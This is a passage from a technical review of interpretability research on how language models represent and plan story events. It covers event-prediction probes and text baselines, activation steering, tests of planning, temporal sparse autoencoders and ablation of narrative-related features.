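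Jung and colleagues built two main baselines with the embedding model gemini-embedding-2. One used a single embedding of the whole story so far. For the other, they cut the story at the ends of events, embedded each piece and averaged the results. They also tried three simpler predictors. They used the same stories, labels and type of probe for all five as for the activations.

| Predictor of the next event | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
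|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | .472 | .430 | .473 | .466 |
| Numbers of sentences and tokens so far | .541 | .520 | .590 | .513 |
| Counts of words and word pairs | .539 | .542 | .608 | .528 |
| Embedding of the whole story so far | .572 | .575 | .673 | .575 |
| Average embedding of the pieces | .611 | .602 | .660 | .567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | .622 | .609 | .653 | .590 |
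| Activations | .701 | .643 | .754 | .656 |

The activations did best in every model, and their advantage over both main baselines was statistically significant. But much of their gain over the base rate could also be obtained from the text. In Qwen, the activations beat the base rate by .213 and the better main baseline by only .041.

Beyond the next event, the advantage over the text nearly vanished:

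| Events ahead | Gain over the base rate, four models | Gain over the better main text baseline, four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .190 to .282 | .041 to .090 |
| 2 | .112 to .215 | .008 to .027 |
| 3 | .091 to .181 | −.014 to .027 |
| 4 | .075 to .160 | −.022 to .026 |

No gain over both text baselines was significant after the first event, probably because some features of a story persist. A story about a family feud will probably contain social events throughout, so anything that identifies it as a family feud will help to predict the fourth event ahead. The embedding model can also identify the feud, although it did not write the story.

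*Why2Speak* (2026) made a similar comparison for a model's decision whether to intervene in a situation. Probes predicted the decision only modestly better than a word-count classifier before the model had reasoned about the situation, but they did much better afterward. Without the word-count baseline, the early probe results might have looked like evidence that the model had already decided.

A text baseline can beat a probe. Sion placed a model in small symbolic worlds and trained a probe to identify a path that the model could have taken but didn't. The probe scored 2.0% on pairs of worlds, while a predictor that used only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. The model's choice can reveal the remaining option by elimination, even if the model never represented that option.

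The next-event advantage in stories seems real, but its size depends on the baseline. The embedding of the last three sentences beat both main baselines for three of the four models, so combining it with an embedding of the whole story might narrow the gap further. The results for later events do not prove that the advantage disappears. OLMo's estimated advantage stayed at about .026 from the second event to the fourth, and an effect of that size could easily have missed significance under the strict correction for 120 tests.

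Researchers could also separate writing from reading more clearly with a baseline in which Qwen reads OLMo's stories and a probe on Qwen's activations predicts OLMo's next event. If this probe did as well as one on OLMo's own activations, the advantage would come from reading fiction well. If the probe on OLMo's activations did better, those activations might contain some preparation for what OLMo was about to write.

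### Steering towards social events

Jung and colleagues also tested whether they could change the events. They added the direction from OLMo's next-event probe for social change to the activations at one layer, from the last token of the prompt to the end of the story. They did the same with the opposite direction and a random one. They generated 100 stories for each condition and strength.

At the two highest strengths, the share of events with each kind of change moved by the following numbers of percentage points:

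| Steering | Social | Internal | World-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards social, strength 16 | +17.1 | −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Away from social, strength 16 | −24.4 | +11.6 | +2.1 |
| Towards social, strength 32 | +26.1 | −16.1 | −24.5 |
| Away from social, strength 32 | −32.7 | +15.7 | +4.0 |

At strength 16, the share of social events was 39% without steering, 57% with steering towards social change and 15% with steering away from it. Steering with the random direction also lowered the share, but by only 6.6 points, compared with 24.4 for steering away from social change. This is good evidence that the social change direction can influence a story's content, but the control is imprecise because the shares of the other kinds of change also changed. An event can have several labels, so an increase in social events did not force the other shares down.

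Steering also damaged some stories. With steering towards social change at strength 32, the annotating model flagged eight of the 100 stories for disruptive repetition and five as degenerate, and found no events in seven. At strength 16, steering towards social change caused none of these problems, but steering away from it produced three degenerate stories and four without events. The researchers counted a story without events as having a social share of zero, but those four stories can account for less than two points of the fall in social share.

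A bigger concern is that strength 16 pushes the activations far beyond their ordinary variation. One unit of strength is the standard deviation of the training stories' scores along the direction at the end of their first event, so strength 16 is a push of 16 standard deviations. At strengths 1, 2 and 4, no change was statistically significant, and at strength 8 only steering away from social change had a significant effect. Che and Li's warning about features pushed outside their normal range applies here. A large push along this direction changes OLMo's stories, but smaller differences along it may have little effect on the stories OLMo normally writes.

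The same method failed in Gemma, although Gemma's next social event was highly decodable. The probe's average precision was .673 against a base rate of .283, the largest gain for social events in any of the four models. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering at low strengths made no clear difference. At strength 8, steering in either direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories were degenerate. At strengths 16 and 32, every steered story was degenerate.

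A direction can therefore predict very well and still be useless for steering. Jung and colleagues can't say whether steering failed because of Gemma itself, the choice of layer or the form of the intervention. Their vector came from probe weights, and a difference of means might have worked better at a single layer, as it did for Bigelow and colleagues. Jung and colleagues chose OLMo for the main experiment because steering had worked there in the pilot, so their success with it is a poor guide to how often the method works.

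### Is lookahead planning?

An activation from before the last two sentences of the bus story might contain information that predicts a change between Ruth and the old man. It might do so for two very different reasons, which *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs.

In pre-caching, a model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. For example, the model might settle on another trip round the route while it is still describing the old man. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. The tension between Ruth and her last passenger affects the next word and also makes a social event more likely a few sentences on.

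Ordinary training can teach a model to prepare for later tokens, because an error at one token also adjusts the computation at the earlier tokens it attended to. Wu and colleagues blocked this part of the correction, a procedure they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the models became. On an artificial task that required preparation, the myopic models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary models nearly solved it. On natural language, myopic training made models about the size of GPT-2 only slightly worse. This suggests that breadcrumbs, features computed to predict the next token that also help with later ones, are enough for most purposes. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

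Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which roughly doubles the perplexity. This increase isn't evidence that the models planned their plots, because myopic training also avoids directly rewarding simpler forms of preparation, such as storing at each token which word came before it so that later layers can find and copy repeated phrases.

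Rofin and colleagues also examined features in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They compared each feature's effect on the predictions for later tokens with its effect on the prediction for the next token. The features that helped most to predict up to five tokens ahead tended to have relatively more effect on the next token, as expected under the breadcrumbs explanation. Five tokens is much shorter than the gap between two events, so longer-range preparation remains possible.

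Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding alone cannot show that a model is planning. A model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 would have very predictable future tokens without planning anything. To count as planning, they require that a representation of the planned word or concept cause the model both to produce it later and to write text that leads up to it. In their simplest example, Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Features for "accountant" are already active at that point, and switching them off makes "an" less likely.

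They also tested a case much closer to plot, in which models read the first sentence of a children's story and had to continue with a sentence that introduced an animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with F1 scores of about 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change.

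The activations that predicted the animal therefore had little influence on the choice. The model could presumably work out a suitable animal later from the rest of the prompt, which the researchers had left unchanged. The sentences also did not lead up to a particular animal. One described "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

Rhyme offers a stricter test because the first line of a couplet restricts how the second can end. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that the coming rhyme was decodable at the line break in the larger models of three families. They then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models kept drawing on the rhyming word in the first line. Two models can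 thus give similar probe results even though only one uses the information at the line break.

The clearest example of planning that Hanna and Ameisen cite comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented the word "rabbit" before starting the next line, and changing that representation altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on couplets, the models met the first condition for planning but mostly failed the second.

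How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar mainly computed information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also computed information about much later steps. Writing fiction may be more like the grammar task for much of a story. The writer of a murder mystery has to plant clues before the solution, but most stories written in response to "Write a long story" can go almost anywhere after the next event.

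Jung and colleagues don't claim that their models plan. A model that only represents what kind of story it is writing could produce their later-event results. The advantage for the next event is more consistent with planning, but breadcrumbs could explain that too, and steering a whole story from its first token doesn't show what the activation at one event end normally does. The rhyme experiment suggests a better test: copy the activation at an event end from a story in which a social event came next into a story in which one didn't, then see what the model writes.

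## Sparse autoencoders and event boundaries

Jung and colleagues needed another model to mark events before they could probe for them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, because it learns a dictionary of directions from the activations alone. It could in principle show where one event ends and the next begins without anyone deciding beforehand what counts as an event. But ordinary SAEs are much better at finding words and grammar than scenes, and since late 2025 several groups have tried to change that.

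### How an SAE works

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of strengths *f*, most of which are zero:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

Training sets *W* and *b*, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of fixed directions *d*, each multiplied by its strength:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

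Here *c* is a constant vector, and each direction belongs to one feature in the dictionary. A dictionary usually has far more directions than an activation has numbers. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, with about 20 features active at each token.

In the original design, training minimises the same kind of sum as in the SAE topic models, reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

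loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

If an activation contains a direction with strength *a*, at right angles to all the others, the strength that minimises the loss is *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 becomes 2.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. The penalty therefore removes weak features but also shrinks strong ones. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep the *K* largest strengths at each token (TopK), or an average of *K* per token across a batch (BatchTopK).

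### Why this suits words better than scenes

Training adds up the loss over many tokens, and nothing in the loss connects one token with the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this in terms of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable strengths under the assumption that

P(strengths at all tokens) = P(strengths at token 1) × P(strengths at token 2) × …

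with the same distribution at every token. Under this assumption, the features active at one token give no information about those at the next, and an activation late in a story needs as many features, on average, as one at the start.

That works well enough for words. In the bus story, a feature for "depot" greatly reduces the error at two tokens and can stay off elsewhere. But Ruth's last run continues for several sentences. A feature for it would take up one of about 20 places at every token, competing with features for the current word and its grammar, so it may flicker on and off even if the model represents the last run throughout.

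The assumption doesn't prevent a feature from staying active. The encoder reads activations that already contain information from earlier tokens, and the loss merely doesn't reward consistency. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that after a feature in an ordinary SAE became active, later activations stayed unusually far along that feature's direction for a while. This effect faded more slowly in real documents than in control texts made of sentences from different documents, so some of the effect reflects what the document is about.

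### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues argue that the independence assumption fits real activations badly. They took activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at the same position in many texts, scaled them to length 1, and calculated

dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between two texts)

The dimension equals *k* if the activations spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions. It grew steadily along the text but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled each text's activations among its positions. They conclude that later activations contain more concepts, so a fixed number of active features will eventually be too small.

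The measurement counts the directions that a whole collection of texts uses at one position, so it doesn't quite show how many a single activation uses, which might be far fewer. If each text had only one active feature, but 50 different features were equally common across the collection, the dimension would be 50. Texts often open in similar ways and then diverge, which would raise the dimension even if every activation contained the same number of concepts.

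The formula also doesn't subtract the mean activation. If the mean accounts for half of each activation's squared length and the rest is spread evenly over 100 directions, the dimension is about 4. If the mean's share falls to 40%, the dimension rises to about 6, although the number of directions hasn't changed.

In their other main measurement, Lubana and colleagues found the weighted sum of earlier activations that came closest to the current one. With a context of 500 tokens, it explained up to 80% of the variance. Five hundred random directions would explain about 22% in Gemma and 12% in Llama, so neighbouring activations have a lot in common. But the researchers fitted the 500 weights to the current activation itself, so the weighted sum is not a forecast of it.

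### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues therefore designed a method, Temporal Feature Analysis, that splits each activation into a part predictable from the context and a new part:

*x*ₜ ≈ *Dp*ₜ + *Dn*ₜ

The columns of *D* are the dictionary directions, *p*ₜ is the predictable code at token *t*, and *n*ₜ is the new code. An attention step computes the predictable code as a weighted average over earlier tokens:

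*p*ₜ = Σ *w*ₜₛ*v*ₛ, for all *s* < *t*

Each *v*ₛ comes from the activation at an earlier token *s*, and the weights *w*ₜₛ are positive and add up to 1. The current activation helps to set the weights, so it influences which earlier tokens count, but it doesn't enter the average itself. An ordinary SAE step then encodes whatever is left over:

*n*ₜ = TopK(*D*ᵀ(*x*ₜ − *Dp*ₜ))

Training minimises the error of the two parts together, with a limit on the number of active features in the new code only:

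loss = ‖*x*ₜ − *D*(*p*ₜ + *n*ₜ)‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty on *n*ₜ)

The independence assumption now applies only to the new code, while the predictable code can change slowly and use many features at once.

The researchers trained this system and three ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B (layer 15 according to the main text, layer 12 according to the appendix). On simple stories, the system explained 73% of the variance, compared with 72% for the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up 76% of the length of the reconstruction but explained only 11% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 64%. The predictable part is large but varies little, so much of it may be the component that all activations share, which any average of earlier activations would reproduce.

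Training can also go wrong because both parts are trained to explain the same activations, and the new part sometimes explains almost everything, leaving very little for the predictable part. This happened often with Llama until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a deep layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant, which they attribute to the model discarding context that no longer helps predict the next token.

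### Following events in short stories

Lubana and colleagues first tested the codes on stories of up to 100 tokens from TinyStories, plotting them in three dimensions with UMAP. The predictable code followed a smooth curve, while the codes from ordinary SAEs followed tangled paths that tended to return to the same place at every "and". UMAP can distort paths, but the researchers also clustered the codes without it. Clusters of the predictable code were mostly continuous stretches of text that seemed to match events, whereas clusters of the SAE codes contained similar words from across the story.

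They then separated slow changes in the activations from fast ones with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Slow changes were those that took about 20 tokens or more per cycle, roughly the length of a sentence or longer. They compared each code with the slow and fast parts using CKA, which measures how closely the similarities between tokens in one representation match those in another. A CKA of 1 means a complete match.

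| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | .75 | .18 |
| New | .19 | .75 |
| ReLU SAE | .37 | .54 |
| TopK SAE | .35 | .54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | .35 | .54 |

For the event-boundary test, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with sudden changes of event, most under 150 tokens, and labelled the events. The researchers checked the labels, which matched their intuitions. They subtracted the average code and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. With the predictable code, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events, but with the new code and the SAEs, similarity was generally low even within an event. The pattern was much the same in Llama, although the researchers had not finished training the Llama versions.

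### How much of this comes from averaging

A weighted average of earlier tokens will usually change slowly, whatever the tokens contain. Suppose the activations were random vectors with nothing in common, and the predictable code were the plain average of all earlier activations. The averages over the first 50 and the first 60 tokens would still have a cosine similarity of √(50/60), or about 0.91. The predictable code's high similarity to slow changes is therefore partly a result of the design. The new code's similarity to fast changes is also partly a result of the design, because that code encodes what remains after subtracting the average.

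The event test has the same weakness, because tokens in the same event are also closer together. For example, if a 120-token story has four events of 30 tokens each and similarity depends only on distance, as exp(−distance/20), the average similarity is 0.63 within events and 0.16 across them, even though the code contains no information about events.

Lubana and colleagues do not report a comparison with a plain moving average of the activations, the obvious control. However, they trained one version to predict activations without a new code. It showed some event structure, but its paths were more tangled, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee results as clean as theirs.

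There is also some evidence that the method learns more than a fixed average. Maps of the similarities between tokens showed blocks, with smaller blocks inside larger ones, and the attention weights formed similar blocks. If only distance mattered, the maps would show an even band along the diagonal. The method therefore seems to average mainly over the current stretch of text. But these stretches might be sentences, or passages with their own vocabulary, and a story designed to change suddenly probably changes its vocabulary at the same time.

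A better test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some separated by an event boundary and others by an ordinary sentence end. Jung and colleagues already distinguish the two. Their software uses punctuation and line breaks to find candidate boundaries, many of which are not event boundaries. The test by Lubana and colleagues also measures average similarity, not how many boundaries the method finds or how many false alarms it raises.

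Their tests outside fiction leave similar doubts. One used 50 sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, and clearer versions like "The sailors man the boat". With the predictable code, the subject and verb codes were about as similar in one version as in the other, but with the SAEs their similarity varied greatly. Lubana and colleagues take this stability as a sign that the predictable code captures the sentence's structure, but a smoothed signal would be stable too.

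In another test, the model read a random walk through a grid of nine words, and a PCA plot of the predictable code reproduced the grid. Averages of recent words would probably reproduce it too, because neighbouring words in the grid also occur close together in the walk. The researchers then replaced part of the last activation using the predictable code for another word in the grid, and the model's next-word predictions changed as the grid implied for four of the nine words. The same procedure failed with ordinary SAEs. These results suggest that the model can use some of what the predictable code contains, at least for word grids.

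### What a moving average can do

Luo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on averaging. In their persistent SAE, each feature has a state *h* that combines its previous state with its current activation *a*:

*h*ₜ = λ*h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)*a*ₜ

This is a moving average in which older tokens have less weight. Training sets a separate λ for each feature, so the data determine how long each feature lasts.

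The researchers joined four sentences from exam questions on different subjects and compared the tokens. The states of the slowest 1% of features were, on average, 0.57 more similar within a sentence than across sentences. For the same features' activations before averaging, the difference was only 0.03, so nearly all of the block structure came from accumulating activations over time. Luo and colleagues describe this as the purpose of the state, which builds up a weak signal that single tokens barely show. But it means that clear blocks on a similarity map are poor evidence of clear blocks in the model's own activations. The example is also a single text in which every change of subject was a sentence boundary.

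They also tried the missing control, a moving average of an ordinary SAE's features with the same λ for every feature. They then used a linear probe to identify the current subject in longer texts that combined material from several exam subjects.

| Representation of Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | AUROC, 1% of features | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | .73 | .52 | .79 |
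| Moving average, λ = 0.9 | .25 | .64 | .91 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | .73 | .80 | .83 |

The persistent SAE kept its reconstruction quality and concentrated the subject in a few features, which makes it easier to interpret. But when all features were used, the plain moving average identified the subject best. Someone who only wants to know when a story changes scene may not need a special SAE. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for video, where smoothing an ordinary SAE's features after training was enough to stop them flickering. Training for consistency, however, also made the features more useful for distinguishing actions.

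The "slow" features still decay quickly relative to the length of a story. Among the Gemma examples that Luo and colleagues list, the slowest feature has a λ of 0.918, so its state loses half its value in about eight tokens. The state has to keep receiving new activations to last through a scene.

Luo and colleagues also trained their own version of Temporal Feature Analysis. It explained 62% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 73% for an ordinary SAE, and its attention step added about a billion parameters. The gap in explained variance contradicts *Priors in Time*, which reported near-equal reconstruction, but the two groups' training set-ups differed and the method can be difficult to train.

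### Event boundaries in human reading

*Priors in Time* draws a looser comparison with people than the word "event" might suggest. Psychologists study event segmentation by asking people to mark where one meaningful unit of a story or film ends and another begins. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) cites work by Nicole Speer and Jeffrey Zacks on how readers treat shifts in time, such as "an hour later", as boundaries. In the bus story, readers would probably mark boundaries at "On Friday" and "At the final stop".

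According to an influential theory by Zacks and colleagues, people keep a mental model of the current event, use it to predict what comes next, and start a new model when their predictions fail. In Temporal Feature Analysis, the predictable code roughly resembles the model of the current event, and a sudden increase in the new code would roughly resemble a failed prediction. Lubana and colleagues observed that the new code mainly reflects sudden changes in a story, but they did not test whether it grows more at event boundaries than at other sentence starts.

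They also compare their smooth curves with brain recordings from people following stories, in which the path of the activity straightens over time. The comparison shows only a resemblance, since they did not check the model's boundaries against boundaries marked by readers. GPT-5 both wrote the stories and labelled the events, so the test shows agreement with one language model's event labels, in stories where the boundaries were meant to be obvious.

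### Slow features without averaging over the past

Bhalla and colleagues avoid the averaging problem almost entirely. Their encoder sees one activation at a time, so any lasting information in its features must already be in each activation. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and add a contrastive loss. For each token *i* in a batch, with high-level features *z*ᵢ and features *y*ᵢ at the token just before it, this loss includes the term

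−log [ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*z*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over the whole batch. The term is small when a token's features resemble those of its real predecessor more than those of other tokens' predecessors. Features that are always on don't help, because they make every pair look alike.

The researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, and different features became active for different texts. Some stayed active into the next text, which may mean that the model still represented the earlier context. When the researchers replaced the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens, a probe became 7 points less accurate at identifying a question's subject and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from. However, a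 letter and a mathematics question differ much more than most adjacent scenes in a story, and features trained to be similar on neighbouring tokens might miss a brief event such as Ruth starting the engine.

A simpler approach is to train the SAE on averages. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations over each turn of a chat and trained an SAE on the results. When a language model judged which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged ones in 88% of their comparisons. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it was correct 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with the strongest token-level ones. Averaging over a scene might similarly reveal that it is a farewell but lose what distinguishes it from other farewells. Averaging also can't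 find event boundaries, because the researcher has to choose the passages first.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and trained an SAE to predict a neighbouring passage. They ran the two passages through Qwen3.5-9B separately, so neither passage's activations contained information from the other. A feature could therefore help predict the neighbour only if it captured something the passages had in common. They then tested the features on pairs of neighbouring passages that shared few words, using them to search for a passage's neighbour among passages of the same length. The neighbour ranked in the top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for their version of the contrastive SAE.

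Another of their SAEs, which reconstructed a passage's own average, had a feature for backtracking, or abandoning one plan for another. After the researchers removed cue words such as "wait", the feature still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while features from token-level SAEs detected under 5%. Changes of plan are common turning points in fiction too, but the researchers tested passages of reasoning, and none of these newer methods has yet been tested on finding events in a story. The passage-prediction method seems well suited to this, because a researcher could check whether its predictions of the next passage get worse where readers mark a boundary.

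## Switching off components linked to narrativity

An SAE can show how a model's activations change over a text, but not whether the model needs any of its features to tell a story. Liu and colleagues tested this by ablation: they looked for components of three base models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) that are more active on texts with high narrativity, switched them off, and measured what the models did worse without them.

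### Selecting and removing components

They considered three kinds of component: attention heads, neurons and SAE features. They measured an attention head's contribution at a token by the length of its output vector. Neurons are the entries of the vector computed in the middle of a feed-forward step. The SAE features came from dictionaries that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the OpenMOSS group had already trained on every layer of these models.

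For each text, the researchers averaged a component's contribution over all tokens except the first, which often has extreme values. They did this for the 13,530 machine-rated passages, with narrativity as the mean of the ratings for agency, event sequencing and world building. They kept every component whose average contribution had a Spearman correlation of at least .5 with narrativity. (Spearman's correlation compares rankings, so the relation needn't be a straight line.)

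To ablate heads and neurons, they set the outputs to zero. For SAE features, they subtracted each selected feature's share from the residual stream at every token after the first:

new activation = activation − Σ (strength × direction)

This keeps whatever part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. As a control, they ablated ten random sets with the same number of components.

The researchers instead used the 394 human-rated passages. For each passage, they measured how much the ablation increased the model's next-token loss, then correlated these increases with the ratings.

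| Model | Component | Number selected | Correlation, selected set | Correlation, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Heads | 2 | −.01 | .06 |
| GPT-2 | Neurons | 2,534 | .84 | −.04 |
| GPT-2 | SAE features | 695 | .83 | .01 |
| Gemma | Heads | 3 | .13 | −.06 |
| Gemma | Neurons | 3,470 | .65 | .02 |
| Gemma | SAE features | 2,529 | .86 | .07 |
| Llama | Heads | 28 | .27 | −.06 |
| Llama | Neurons | 4,157 | .65 | .01 |
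| Llama | SAE features | 1,211 | .84 | .04 |

Switching off the selected SAE features, at most 0.6% of each model's total, made all three models worse at predicting stories in particular. The results for attention heads are much weaker, but very few heads passed the threshold.

### What the models wrote

Next, the researchers gave Gemma and Llama 900 prompts, half asking for a story and half for an explanation, about 90 topics such as a teacher, jealousy or erosion. (GPT-2 couldn't write coherently enough.) Two language models rated the results from 1 to 5. Ablating SAE features changed the average ratings as follows:

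| | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, selected features | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma, random features | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama, selected features | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Llama, random features | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

These averages combine stories and explanations, so they understate the effect on stories. Llama's explanations started at an average agency of 1.78, so their average could fall by at most 0.78 points. For the overall average to fall by 1.53, the average for stories must have fallen by at least 2.28.

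Ablating the selected features also raised the share of outputs that were highly repetitive or nearly empty, from 2.1% to 12.7% in Gemma and from 8.1% to 14.1% in Llama. Excluding these outputs changed the average falls in score by no more than 0.11 points, so they don't explain the loss of narrativity. Ablating neurons had a smaller effect (agency fell by 0.67 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama), and ablating heads had little more effect than ablating random heads.

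### Story endings, science questions and hallucination

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the features matter for understanding stories. In the main test, XStoryCloze, a model reads four sentences of a story and has to give the right ending a higher probability than a wrong one. The table shows, in percentage points, the change in accuracy after ablating the selected features minus the change after ablating random ones.

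| Test | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Story endings, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Story endings, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Story endings, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Story endings, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| Questions about personal stories (CosmosQA) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| School science questions (OpenBookQA) | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Truth or common misconception (TruthfulQA) | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Faithful or invented reply (FaithDial) | −2.0 | −0.7 |
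| Supported or unsupported reply (BEGIN) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

OpenBookQA was the control because it requires reasoning but no story. Ablating the selected features lowered accuracy on it by only half a point in each model, so the ablation didn't simply damage the models in general. Gemma's score of +2.6 reflects a larger drop of 3.1 points from ablating the random sets, not an improvement in accuracy.

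The contrast with story endings is hard to interpret because the tests have different formats. In XStoryCloze, the model scores whole narrative sentences, whereas in OpenBookQA it only chooses a letter from A to D. CosmosQA also uses letters, so it is a fairer comparison with OpenBookQA. The difference between those two is still in the expected direction, but much smaller. Some of the damage to performance on story endings may therefore come from a reduced ability to predict narrative sentences rather than a failure to follow the story.

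The researchers had selected the features using only English texts. In Gemma, ablating them also harmed performance on story endings in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but in Llama the effect was significant only in English. In the other three languages, ablating Llama's 28 selected attention heads had more effect than ablating its features, lowering accuracy by 1.8 to 2.8 points more than ablating random heads did.

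The hallucination tests were based on a theory that models invent facts by filling gaps with plausible narrative. The theory predicts that removing narrative features should make models favour the truth. The TruthfulQA results fit this prediction, the FaithDial results contradict it in Gemma, and BEGIN shows no clear effect. These tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't measure how often a model would invent facts in its own writing. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons. Nine tests on three kinds of component in two models make 54 comparisons, about three of which would be significant by chance. The TruthfulQA results could easily be due to chance, though the English story results are far too large for this to matter.

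### Agency, events and worlds

To see whether the model's features follow Herman's categories, Liu and colleagues assigned each one to the dimension that it correlated with most strongly. They then ablated the three groups separately. These are the changes for story prompts:

| Features ablated | Gemma: agency | Gemma: events | Gemma: world | Llama: agency | Llama: events | Llama: world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
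| Agency | −2.48 | −1.96 | −1.60 | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event | −1.19 | −1.55 | −0.92 | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World | −1.10 | −1.17 | −0.77 | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

If the categories fitted perfectly, ablating each group of features would mainly affect its own dimension. Event features came closest, but ablating agency features damaged event sequencing more than ablating event features did. In Gemma, that could be because there were almost twice as many agency features, but Llama had 416 agency features and 414 event features. Ablating world features had no selective effect, and it harmed world building less than ablating either of the other groups.

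Even the apparent selectivity of the agency features may come from the rating scale. Llama's unablated stories averaged 4.05 for agency and 3.27 for event sequencing, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so agency could drop further. Ablating agency features caused 78% of the possible drop in agency, but 89% of the possible drop in event sequencing. Event features still appear selective by this measure, since ablating them caused 70% of the possible drop in event sequencing, compared with 32% for agency and 40% for world building.

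The link between agency and events may also come from stories themselves. Most events in a story happen to someone, so a text without characters has few events to put in order. For example, when prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unablated Llama wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. Without agency features, it wrote advice on bicycle repair, starting with identifying the problem. Without event features, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to go to the park, but nothing happens in the story. Without world features, it still wrote a story about a flat tyre.

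### What the feature labels are worth

The names of these features come from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. Language models wrote the names based on texts that activate each feature, which is the standard procedure according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025).

Many of the labels fit what their features correlated with. A Llama feature labelled "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences" correlated most strongly with agency, and a GPT-2 feature for physical spaces correlated most strongly with world building. The word "action" appeared in 23% of the 4,434 labels, and "emotional" in 12%.

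Other labels have nothing to do with narrative. One Gemma feature, labelled "punctuation and sentence endings", has a correlation of .86 with narrativity. The design of the dataset may partly explain this. Every passage has five sentences, and the researchers averaged activity over tokens. A feature that is equally active at every full stop would have the same total activity in each passage, but that total would be divided by 75 tokens in a passage of short sentences and by 250 in a passage from a contract. The feature could correlate strongly with narrativity just because stories tend to have shorter sentences. However, a model can also store information about a sentence at its full stop, so the label might be incomplete.

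Nearly identical labels also ended up in different groups. Gemma has punctuation features in the agency, events and world building groups. To measure how informative the labels were, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a feature's dimension from its label alone, using two models' features for training and the third's for testing. Its macro-averaged F1 was .53 to .58. A language model given no training examples scored .47 to .50, and guessing would score .33. The labels contain some information about the dimensions but are poor evidence about any single feature.

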